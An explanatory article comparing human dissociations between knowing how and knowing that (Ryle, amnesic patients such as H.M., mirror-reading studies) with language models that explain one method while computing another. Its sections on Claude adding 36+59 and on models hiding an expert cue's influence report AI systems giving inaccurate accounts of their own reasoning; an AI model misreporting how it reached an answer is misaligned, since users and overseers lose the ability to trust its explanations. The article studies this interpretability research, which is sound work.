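# Human Dissociations Between Knowing How and Knowing That, and Language Models That Explain One Method While Using Another

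## Declarative and procedural knowledge, and how a gap between them is shown

Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts and events that a person can recall and state, such as the capital of Italy or what happened at a wedding. Procedural knowledge is knowledge that a person shows by performing a task, such as riding a bicycle, typing or speaking grammatically, whether or not they can describe how they do it. The two often go together, as in a driving instructor who can both drive and explain how. But a person can also have one without the other, and psychologists have studied such cases for decades. More recently, researchers have found something similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can add two numbers by one method and describe a different one when a user asks. An explain-execute gap is a mismatch either between the method a person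 or model describes and the method that produced the answer, or between being able to state a method and being able to carry it out.

### From Ryle to memory research

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its modern form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) by separating knowing how from knowing that. He was attacking what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing certain facts. His best-known objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, is a regress. Considering a fact is itself something a person can do well or stupidly. If acting intelligently always required first considering a fact intelligently, that act of considering would require another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

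Ryle also borrowed an argument from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too but still does not draw the conclusion, and adding more statements of the same sort does not help. For Ryle, someone knows a rule of inference when they make inferences that conform to it, which is different from citing the rule.

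Some philosophers now reject this picture. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, and to know this in a "practical" manner. The word "practical" is important because someone whose instructor points at a swimmer and says "you could swim like that" has learned a true fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. The dispute is unsettled, but a narrower point matters more here, and defenders of Stanley's side rely on it themselves. Knowing how to perform a task differs from knowing how to explain how one performs it.

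Psychologists took up Ryle's terms around 1980. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that amnesic patients could learn new skills although they were very poor at remembering new facts and events. They compared this to "knowing how" and "knowing that" and wrote that the distinction "is honored by the nervous system" (quoted in De Brigard, *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems*). *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) distinguishes declarative memory, which is expressed through recollection, from nondeclarative memory, which is expressed through performance. Declarative memory depends on the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. A single event can leave both kinds of memory. A child knocked down by a large dog may remember the fall and also keep a lasting fear of dogs, which feels like a character trait rather than a memory. Squire's term "nondeclarative" is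 broader than "procedural" because it also covers effects that are not skills, such as completing MOT as MOTEL after recently seeing that word.

The survey *Unconscious knowledge* uses "procedural" only for knowledge that its owner cannot, even in principle, put into words. By that definition, all procedural knowledge involves a gap between doing and saying, whereas under the looser definition above, an experiment has to demonstrate the gap.

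### Single and double dissociations

Researchers usually show such a gap with a dissociation, a finding that a person has lost all or part of one ability while another is intact. A single dissociation is weak evidence that two abilities depend on separate systems. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. It would be odd to infer a separate brain system for each, because rare words are harder to read and a damaged reading system fails on harder material first.

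In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, which he named double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. Difficulty alone does not easily explain this pattern, because A would have to be the harder task for one patient and the easier task for the other. In 1996 Knowlton and colleagues found a double dissociation between declarative and procedural memory. They gave two groups of patients a weather-prediction task in which the cues were only probably right, so people learned by trial and error. Amnesic patients with medial temporal damage learned the task, but patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects a different brain region, the striatum, never mastered it. On a recognition test, the Parkinson's patients did as well as healthy people, while the amnesic patients did very badly.

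Two patients can each do better on a different task even when one system serves both tasks. Suppose performance on the first task falls little with mild damage but sharply with severe damage, while performance on the second falls steadily. A mildly injured patient might score 90 on the first task and 70 on the second, and a severely injured patient 10 and 30. This looks like a double dissociation, but the mildly injured patient does better on both tasks. Shallice therefore compares the patients with each other on each task, and requires that patient A do better than patient B on one and B do better than A on the other.

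Ashby and Ell give the general reason in *Single Versus Multiple Systems of Learning and Memory*. Let F₁(x | T) be the probability that an animal with brain lesion 1 learns task T within x trials, and F₂(x | T) the same for lesion 2. If both tasks use one system, and lesion 1 damages that system more, then F₂(x | T) ≥ F₁(x | T) for both tasks and every x, so animals with lesion 2 are always at least as likely to have learned the task. In a true crossover, the inequality reverses for one of the tasks, which a single system with a single degree of damage does not produce.

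A double dissociation is evidence for separate systems, but it does not prove that they exist. Davies treats the step from one to the other as an inference to the best available explanation, and there are other explanations. For instance, two components might both serve both tasks, with each task relying more on a different one. Work on artificial neural networks has added further possible explanations. De Brigard doubts the clean split between declarative and procedural memory in particular, partly because even people with severe amnesia can still learn some new facts.

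### When can one say that a person cannot report what they know?

Studies of healthy people rarely show a double dissociation. Typically, people perform a task well but give a poor verbal report, or account of how they did it. This is a single dissociation, so it is open to the same objection, that saying may just be harder than doing. Shanks and St. John (1994) made the objection precise in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. They reviewed claims that experiments had shown learning without awareness, and set two requirements for such claims.

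The first, which they call the Information Criterion, is that the question must ask for the information that the person's performance actually depends on. The second, the Sensitivity Criterion, is that the question must be able to draw out all the relevant conscious knowledge. Because it is hard to show that any question does this, they instead accept a question that is at least as sensitive to conscious knowledge as the performance measure is.

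An invented case shows how each can fail. A trainee in a parcel depot learns by trial and error to put parcels in a left or a right bin. The experimenter's rule is that parcels for towns north of the river go left, but the trainee learns only that parcels with postcodes beginning with a 4 go left. Half the parcels go north, and nine in ten northern postcodes begin with a 4, compared with one in ten southern postcodes. Her rule therefore sorts 90% of parcels correctly, which is exactly the accuracy she reaches after a week. When the experimenter asks what the rule about the towns was, she has no idea. He concludes that she has a skill she cannot explain, although he has not asked about the postcode rule she uses.

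Now suppose he leaves the towns out of his question and asks her, in an office at the end of her shift, "What were you going by?" She says that she just got a feel for it. This question allows the right answer, but she has to answer it without the labels, the bins and the pace of the work, which she had while sorting. With a parcel in her hand, she might well have mentioned the fours. A fairer test would show her the same labels at the same bench and change only the instructions, asking her to say which part of the label matters. If she still could not say, and still sorted well, the experimenter would have much better evidence of a gap between her procedural and declarative knowledge.

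Shanks and St. John found both faults in a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, in which people searched for a target on a screen divided into quadrants. The target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on every seventh trial. People got faster over 4,608 of these seventh trials, slowed down when the rule changed, and could not report any of the rules. Lewicki and colleagues counted a report as correct only if it gave a complete sequence. But the sixth trial alone helped predict the seventh. After a target in quadrant A, two of the four quadrants were twice as likely as the others. A person who had learned a few such fragments would speed up, but would have counted as unaware even if able to state them. The researchers also asked the verbal question without the screen and keyboard that had prompted the fast responses.

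Questioning people during the task instead of afterwards can also distort the measure of what they know. In one study that Shanks and St. John cite, people seemed aware of 18% of the relationships between stimuli when the experimenters tested them only at the end, and of 77% when they had also answered questions about the relationships during learning. The earlier questions had drawn their attention to those relationships.

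They concluded in 1994 that no line of research they reviewed had satisfactorily established unconscious learning, and that people who could not state a rule had often memorised examples or fragments instead of learning the rule. An experiment that fails the two criteria leaves open whether the person could have explained the skill.

### Four patterns that look alike

"They can do it but they can't explain it" covers at least four different findings.

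Some people with amnesia have a skill but no memory of the training. They have lost the memory of the episode, but may still be able to state what they learned. Shanks and St. John give the example of someone who has forgotten an experiment in which a tone came before an electric shock, but who still knows, and can say, that the tone means a shock is coming. They therefore set aside much of the evidence from amnesia when asking whether people can learn a relationship without being aware of it.

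Other people remember the training but cannot state the rule. Native speakers are the standard example, because few non-linguists can explain the grammar their sentences follow. The two criteria matter most in such cases, because the speaker, like the parcel sorter, may be relying on something other than the rule the investigator has in mind.

People can also sincerely give a false account of what they do, which psychologists call confabulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ball players who, to catch a ball, make their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times during its flight. The players believe they follow the ball the whole time. They can readily explain what they do, so a test that only checked whether people could produce an explanation would miss that the explanation was false.

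Finally, in verbal overshadowing, people can become worse at recognising something they saw, or repeating something they did, after describing it in words. The description may still be accurate. The effect is a change in performance after the description, so a researcher needs a comparison group that did not describe anything.

A person can show one of these patterns without the others, so each pattern needs its own evidence. This also applies to any comparison between a person and a machine.

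### What a language model is, and what it means for one to execute or explain

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number splits into several. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. Each layer recalculates every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. The weights are the numbers that determine how the layers calculate, and a large model has many billions of them. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token, so a 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes.

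The weights start out as random numbers and get their useful values from training. The model receives a stretch of real text and gives some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The error is −log p, which is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. Calculus then gives, for each weight w, the direction in which a small change would lower the error L, and the training program takes a small step that way:

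w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent. Developers repeat it over trillions of tokens of text, and then continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as helpful conversations. At no point does a programmer write in a method for adding numbers. If a model can add, it is because training arrived at weights that get sums right, by whatever route.

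For a model, executing a task means carrying out the computation that produces the answer, in one or more forward passes. Explaining means producing text about how it got the answer, which takes further forward passes with the same weights. These later passes can use intermediate results from the earlier ones, so an accurate explanation is possible in principle. But training on text favours explanations that resemble those in the training text, whether or not they are accurate. When people write about addition, they mostly describe the method they learned at school.

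Explaining a method and carrying it out are harder to tell apart when a model writes out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. The model reads these steps as it continues, so they can be part of carrying out the method even though they look like an explanation of it.

One advantage of studying models is that a researcher with access to the weights can record every number in a forward pass and alter some of them to see whether the answer changes, whereas a psychologist must infer a person's method from speed, errors and the effects of brain damage. Interpreting the model's numbers is hard, but it lets researchers directly compare what the model computed with its written explanation.

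## A language model adds 36 and 59 and describes another method

The best-known case of a language model describing a method it did not use involves a two-digit sum. In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a series of case studies of its lightweight model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one study, the researchers traced part of the computation by which the model adds 36 and 59. They also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers had found no carrying step in the computation they traced.

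### What an attribution graph is

An attribution graph is a partial map of what contributed to one output of a model. Drawing one requires finding parts of the model that a person can label. A model's layers contain neurons, units that each combine their inputs into a single number. Lindsey and colleagues thought that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. They therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons. It has 30 million units, which they call features, and only a few hundred are active on a typical token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. If it is active on 36, 76 and 116 but not on 35, "ends in 6" is a reasonable label.

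For a given prompt, the graph joins up the features that were active. Each arrow has a number attached:

contribution of s to t = a_s × w_st

where a_s is how active feature s was, and w_st is the strength of its connection to feature t on that prompt. The researchers follow these contributions backwards from the output token to the words of the prompt, drop the weak ones, and group features with similar roles by hand.

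The second network imitates the original imperfectly, so the graph includes "error nodes" for whatever it failed to reproduce, and researchers cannot interpret these. The second network also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining them. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

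### How the model gets to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". The researchers plotted the activity of each feature that was active on the equals sign, over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that responds to the size of the total appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to final digits appears as a regular grid.

One pathway estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. These labels are approximate, so 59 appears as both 57 and 60.

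A second, parallel pathway computes the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into a second feature, for adding a number that ends in 9. The second feeds into a third, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and which promotes sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the third a lookup table feature because it works like an entry in the addition table that many people have memorised.

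Each pathway raises the scores of the answers compatible with it, and the model needs both to produce 95. The estimate favours numbers around 92, and the last-digit pathway favours numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, so only 95 has strong support from both. The estimate can be off by several units, as it is here, and the answer can still be correct.

There is a mathematical reason for the lookup step. Suppose a feature receives an input u(a) from the first digit and v(b) from the second, and becomes active when u(a) + v(b) is above zero. Could it detect directly that two digits add up to 5? It would have to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. But

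[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right is too, so the feature is also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes 5. A network of such units needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits can provide.

Experiments on the original model mostly agree with the graph. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

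The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a list of academic references, the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active just before the model wrote the year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit pathway is a real and general part of how the model adds.

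### The question and the reply

To get the model to describe its method, Lindsey and colleagues put the sum in a short conversation. They asked for 36+59 in one word, and the model answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They drew a new graph for this conversation, again working back from the 95, and found the same groups of features as before, so the conversational wording had not switched the model to the school method.

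They conclude that the model can add but has no insight into how it does so, which they attribute to how it learns. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learns to add because training adjusts its weights until its sums are correct.

This fits the training procedure described in the previous section. Training adjusts the same weights on both worked sums and people's accounts of how they added, but it doesn't reward the model for giving explanations that match its computation. Developers could add training that rewards a model for accurate reports about itself.

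Still, Lindsey and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and report no experiment that tests it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, says more cautiously that the mismatch "may reflect" the two ways of learning. One could test the explanation by training a model on text in which people add 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. If the model then described that method while its addition features stayed the same, the explanation would have much better support.

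### What the mismatch does and does not establish

The graph traces how the model produced the token 95, and nobody published a corresponding graph for the words "carried the 1". The model wrote those words in later forward passes, which could in principle have drawn on the features for 6+9 or on the estimate of 92. They could also have relied only on the visible text, since 36, 59 and 95 are enough to write out the school method, and the reply would look the same in either case.

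Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to answer this kind of question in a different task. He gave models multiple-choice questions and told them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models whose explanations he checked, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. He then looked for signs that the models still used the expert's opinion in computing their explanations. In the most promising case, altering the model's internal representation of that opinion had a clear effect, but a control alteration fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed his test on one measure, although the alterations he compared there differed in size. He leaves open whether explanations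 draw on the causes of the answers they explain, and the question is also open for 36+59.

The reply is also partly right, because it mentions 6+9 and the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The school method then carries the 1 from 15 into the tens column. In the graph, the 6 and 9 yield only the final 5, and the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum. The claim that the model described a method it did not use is therefore fair for the second half of the reply but too strong for the first.

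Claude might carry a 1 in some part of the computation that the graph missed, although there is no direct evidence that it does. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal numbers, can read off carries in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, but this does not show that the model uses them. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) took pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 was carried into a certain column, and swapped the internal carry information between them. If the model relied on that information, one digit of the answer should have changed and the others should have stayed the same. With the better of two swapping methods, this happened in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and in 1.6% for an earlier version. With the other method,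 it never happened. Dalton notes that the swaps may have failed because of the methods' limits. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) similarly found that probes could decode the intermediate steps of a calculation in another network, but the causal route they traced did not pass those steps on to the output.

The wording of the question also matters. A pupil whose teacher asks "How did you get that?" will usually take it as a request to show that the answer is right. If the model's reply is a justification, it is a sound one, because each step is valid and the steps lead to 95. But "I added the ones" is a statement about what happened, and a user would naturally take it as one. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when they ask people how they did a sum in their heads.

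Lindsey and colleagues are unusually well placed to meet the Information Criterion, one of Shanks and St. John's two criteria for human studies, because their evidence about what the answer depends on does not come from the model's own account. They do less well on the Sensitivity Criterion, because they report only one open question, which asked for a brief answer. A more sensitive test would use many sums and several wordings, and would ask the model which of several descriptions fits best, including "estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately".

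The evidence about the model's addition is broader than the evidence about its self-description. The plots cover 10,000 sums, and the lookup feature also appears in reference lists and tables of astronomical measurements. The model's published explanation concerns one sum in one conversation with one small model. The researchers also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where the method worked. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a fraction of the computation.

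### Other accounts of how models add

Several groups have studied arithmetic in other models with other methods, and their results make it more likely that the traced route is roughly right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) classified individual neurons by the patterns they respond to, such as a number within a certain range. Each neuron promotes the answers that fit its pattern. Across several models, these neurons together explained most of the accuracy on arithmetic prompts. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and the two pathways in Claude look like a small, organised example of one.

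Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that language models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. The helix can be pictured as several clock faces, each with a different number of positions. On a face with 10 positions, each step is 36 degrees, so the 6 of 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 of 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. On a face with 100 positions, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, and they add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers on this face are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly inaccurate reading could confuse 95 with 94 or 96. The face with 10 positions resolves this by showing that the last digit is 5.

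This is similar to how the graph splits the work between a rough estimate of the whole sum and an exact calculation of its last digit. It also shows how a system can add without carrying. When the small face completes a full turn, it drops the ten that a child would carry, but the large face has already counted that ten.

The lookup features may be partly a product of the method. In a 2025 review of research on attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, write that networks trained to imitate a model in this way can "shatter" a smooth geometric structure into many separate entries, and they give addition as an example. Claude's last-digit pathway may therefore be a rotation that the tool displays as a table. Each graph also shows only how the model handled one particular sum, so finding a general procedure requires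 comparing many graphs. The model's reply would be inaccurate in either case, but the method it is compared with is also a simplification.

Some evidence fits the school method better. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for each digit position of an answer, and a model built like that would come closer to "I added the ones, then the tens". However, *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel et al., 2025) found that models writing out a sum from left to right anticipate carries by looking only one digit ahead. This can produce errors in sums such as 247+154, which is 401. To get the 4, a model must account for the carry from the ones, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and so adds 1 to the hundreds. A model that looks only at the tens gets 4+5=9, predicts no carry, and starts its answer with a 3. A system that had completed the school method before writing its first digit would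 not make this error.

The clearest case of an unexpected method comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant internal numbers from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. When they copied in the other direction, from 6+8 to a question about months, it tended to output February. The model uses the same small group of neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching off 28 neurons in one layer cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

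None of these studies shows a second mismatch between a model's method and its own account of that method. Feucht and colleagues looked for the mechanism and did not ask Llama how it found the month, and neither Nikankin and colleagues' abstract nor Kantamneni and Tegmark's mentions asking a model how it adds. Asking Llama about the months would be a good test. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same work by Goodfire, the company where much of it was done, begins by asking whether the reader would count through the months or picture them in a circle. If Llama said it had counted, its account would share no step with the traced method, and the mismatch would be clearer than in 36+59.

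Carrying can be part of what a model does when it writes out its working before the answer. In Dalton's experiments, the final version of Olmo was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it reasoned in writing than when it gave only the answer. Preventing it from attending to its own statements about carries disturbed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. Claude wrote "carried the 1" after it had given the answer, 95, so those words cannot have helped produce the answer. If the researchers had asked for the working first, nearly the same sentence might have described a step the model was taking.

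As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 36+59 question on a newer model. A repeat would need care because the 2025 result became well known and may be in later models' training text. A model that described an estimate and a last-digit lookup might be repeating what people have written about Claude.

Newer work offers a way to find out which parts of a computation a model could report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of internal representations that Claude can put into words, and a much larger amount of processing that it cannot. Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which the researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The words "nine" and then "seven" appeared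 in the reportable set. Other skills largely bypass this set. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in it while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A two-digit sum that a model answers in one forward pass could resemble either case. If the estimate of 92 and the final 5 never entered the reportable set, the model would have had little on which to base an accurate explanation.

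## Amnesic patients who learned mirror drawing and mirror reading

Psychologists have studied people with brain damage to separate what people can do from what they can recall and state. The patient they cite most often is Henry Molaison, known in the research literature as H.M. He had severe epilepsy, with more than 50 major seizures a year and many minor ones every day, despite medication at near-toxic doses. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed both of his hippocampi and much of the surrounding tissue to treat the seizures.

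The surgery helped with the epilepsy. In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) report that over the next 14 years he had a major seizure only about once every two or three years. His IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 118 in 1962. But he could no longer form lasting memories of most new facts and events. He did not recognise neighbours who got to know him after 1953. He spent six months of weekdays in a workshop, on tasks such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard displays, and could not describe the job, the place or the way there. "Every day is alone in itself," he once said. He kept his memories of school and his early jobs. He could also hold about six digits in mind for a moment, so he could understand and carry out an instruction.

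### Tracing a star in a mirror

Seven years after the operation, Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. The mirror disrupted the usual link between what he saw and how he had to move. Beginners tend to push the pencil the wrong way, especially at the corners. H.M. made fewer errors with practice and improved over three days. But Stanley and Krakauer (2013) recount in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that on each day he had no memory of the task and did not even find it familiar. A language model after training is similar in that it has abilities but no memory of acquiring them.

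Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) reported in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that H.M. still had the mirror-tracing skill after a year. The amnesic patients in that study also did as well as healthy people when they switched to a different pattern, so they had learned something more general than how to trace one shape.

In 1968 Suzanne Corkin reported that H.M. had also improved at repetitive tapping, two-handed tracking and rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a small metal target as it goes round on a turntable. But McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, point out that H.M. did markedly worse than healthy people on everything except tapping, and that his progress was slow and erratic. Amnesia may not fully explain this, because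 he had mildly impaired coordination in his arms, perhaps from before the operation, and his epilepsy drugs had probably affected his cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

H.M. could not learn every manual task. Milner and colleagues describe a maze of metal bolt-heads in which he had to find and remember a route with 28 choice points. Healthy people learned it in fewer than 25 attempts, while H.M. made no progress in 215. When the researchers covered all but a small corner of the maze, he needed 155 attempts to learn the very short route that was left. His difficulty was in remembering the sequence of turns, which a person could write down as a list, and not in steering the stylus.

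H.M.'s result on a card-sorting test comes closer to a false explanation than his drawing of the star does. He had to work out from the examiner's responses whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the correct principle kept changing. In 1962 he did very well, going through all three principles twice in 84 cards. At the end, though, he assumed that he had used the same principle throughout. This is an explain-execute gap, but it probably arose because he had forgotten the earlier principles. He might well have named each one correctly while he was using it.

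### Reading words in a mirror

A single patient with unusual brain damage, a history of seizures and years of medication is a weak basis for a general claim about memory. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire tested eight amnesic patients and six healthy people on a different skill. Oudman and colleagues describe the study in detail in their work on Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows a lack of thiamine, usually in people with alcoholism.

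Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, as Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) report in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*. Three others had memory problems after electroconvulsive therapy, and one had a brain injury.

Each card showed three nouns in mirror-reversed print. The participants read them aloud and pressed a button when they finished. Half of the triads recurred throughout the experiment, and the other half were new each time. Everyone completed five blocks of ten triads on each of three consecutive days, and one more block about three months later.

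The patients got faster at reading new words at the same rate as the healthy participants, and still had the skill three months later. Both groups sped up more on repeated words, but the patients gained less from the repetition. The patients were also poor at recognising which words they had read.

This design separates two sources of improvement that most tasks mix together. Practice on new words can only help a person get better at reading mirrored print in general. With repeated words, the person can also benefit from having met those particular words. If the two benefits simply add up, then

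benefit from the particular words = gain on repeated words − gain on new words

Suppose, with invented figures, that a healthy woman takes 20 seconds to read each card at the start. By the third day she takes 10 seconds for a new card and 4 for a repeated one. Learning to read mirrored print saved her 10 seconds per card, and having seen the words before saved another 6 on repeated cards. An amnesic patient who also goes from 20 to 10 seconds on new cards, but only to 8 on repeated ones, has learned the skill just as well but gained only 2 seconds from having seen the words.

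Cohen and Squire concluded that the brain handles procedural, or "rule-based", information separately from declarative, or "data-based", information. They use these terms in a passage that De Brigard quotes, and they compared the distinction to Ryle's. The patients had learned a procedure for reading mirrored words, but remembered much less about the words they had read.

The result also partly answers the usual objection to a single dissociation, that a damaged system fails on harder material first. The new words were harder, since everyone read them more slowly, yet the patients fell behind on the easier, repeated words. With only eight patients and six healthy people, though, the study could have missed a modest difference in how fast they learned. Oudman and colleagues list the two groups' learning rates as equivalent, but when summarizing this study and two later ones, they write that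 Korsakoff patients need extra sessions to learn mirror reading.

A later study by Martone and colleagues (1984) found the opposite pattern in a second group of patients. Eight people with Korsakoff's syndrome learned to read mirrored words at a normal rate but did not recognise the words afterwards. Ten people with Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, recognised the words but did not learn the skill at a normal rate. Each group did better than the other on one of the two measures, which is the crossover that Shallice requires for a double dissociation.

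Neither experiment shows that the patients had a skill they could not explain. The researchers asked the patients whether they recognised the words, not how they read them. Many healthy people who have learned to read mirrored print could probably say little more than that they read from right to left.

One patient with Korsakoff's syndrome did have a skill that he could not explain. In a study by Charness and colleagues, he learned a procedure for squaring two-digit numbers over seven sessions on separate days. He became as fast at it as seven healthy people, but he could not describe the procedure when asked, and he could not cope with exceptions to it. The researchers suggested that each step had come to trigger the next directly, without his consulting a description of the whole. This is only one patient, but the task had several steps, and the researchers asked him about the method itself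 rather than about the sessions.

### Larger groups and more lifelike tasks

The largest of these studies, *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia* (Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, 1994), used rotor pursuit to compare 28 amnesic patients with 66 healthy people. Fifteen patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe, and thirteen had damage to the basal forebrain, another region that memory depends on. All 28 learned the task normally. One more patient, Boswell, had damage to both regions and one of the most severe impairments of declarative learning on record. Two years later he had kept the skill as well as healthy people had.

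Other people with medial temporal damage learned rotor pursuit normally, so H.M.'s poor scores on it are less likely to have come from his amnesia. Their results also show that the finding does not depend on one surgeon's operation. However, keeping a stylus on a moving target is an unusually simple skill, because the target is always in view and the only decision is where to move next.

Ten years later, Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues (2004) tested more lifelike tasks in *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia*. Ten amnesic patients and 25 healthy people wove fabric on a loom using a five-step, two-handed routine, poured water into narrow cylinders from a height, traced moving shapes, followed targets with a joystick and pressed buttons in a fixed order. The patients improved about as much as the healthy people on all five tasks, but they recalled only 15% of the answers on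 a questionnaire about the tasks, compared with 79% for the healthy group. Two months later, both groups could still weave well, but neither had retained the button sequence.

Amnesic patients can learn only some tasks in this way. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Six amnesic patients did not improve as healthy people did on a version with five discs, which takes at least 31 moves. One patient with Korsakoff's syndrome did learn a version with three discs, which takes seven moves. A longer solution requires more planning and keeping track of moves, so we cannot tell from these results whether the patients failed to learn the skill or lacked other abilities the puzzle requires.

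### Did H.M. need the instructions?

Jason Stanley, the philosopher who argued alongside Williamson that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and John Krakauer, a neurologist, think that psychologists drew the wrong lesson from H.M. Every time he did the mirror task, someone explained it to him, and he used the explanation. He later forgot the explanation, but that does not show that he never needed it. According to Stanley and Krakauer, amnesic patients in later studies also needed instruction each day to do any of the tasks.

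Stanley and Krakauer's main example is a study by Roy and Park (2010), *Dissociating the memory systems mediating complex tool knowledge and skills*, which used unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking at them. Stanley and Krakauer write of "patients", but the study tested only one amnesic person, D.A., alongside healthy people. D.A. got better at handling the tools, but only with fresh instructions every day.

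On this view, "motor acuity" improves in such cases, meaning that movements become smoother and vary less from one attempt to the next. Stanley and Krakauer compare this to getting better at seeing whether a line is tilted, which a person can do without learning any fact about lines. A skill in the ordinary sense also includes choosing the right action. A tennis player has to know what a racket is for and when to switch to a drop shot, and nobody would call someone skilled at tennis if they had to be told this again before each match. Stanley and Krakauer also take from Aristotle the idea that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose, as Ryle's clown does when he trips to make children laugh. That requires knowing what one could do to begin the action. They conclude that H.M. acquired the precision that is part of a motor skill, but not the skill itself.

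This is a serious objection to equating skill with procedural memory. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people can do things they cannot explain, because Stanley and Krakauer do not think that people must be able to put their factual knowledge into words. They give the example of a boxer who cannot describe how he fights left-handers but can swing his fists and say "this is how". In their view, he knows a fact even though he cannot describe it.

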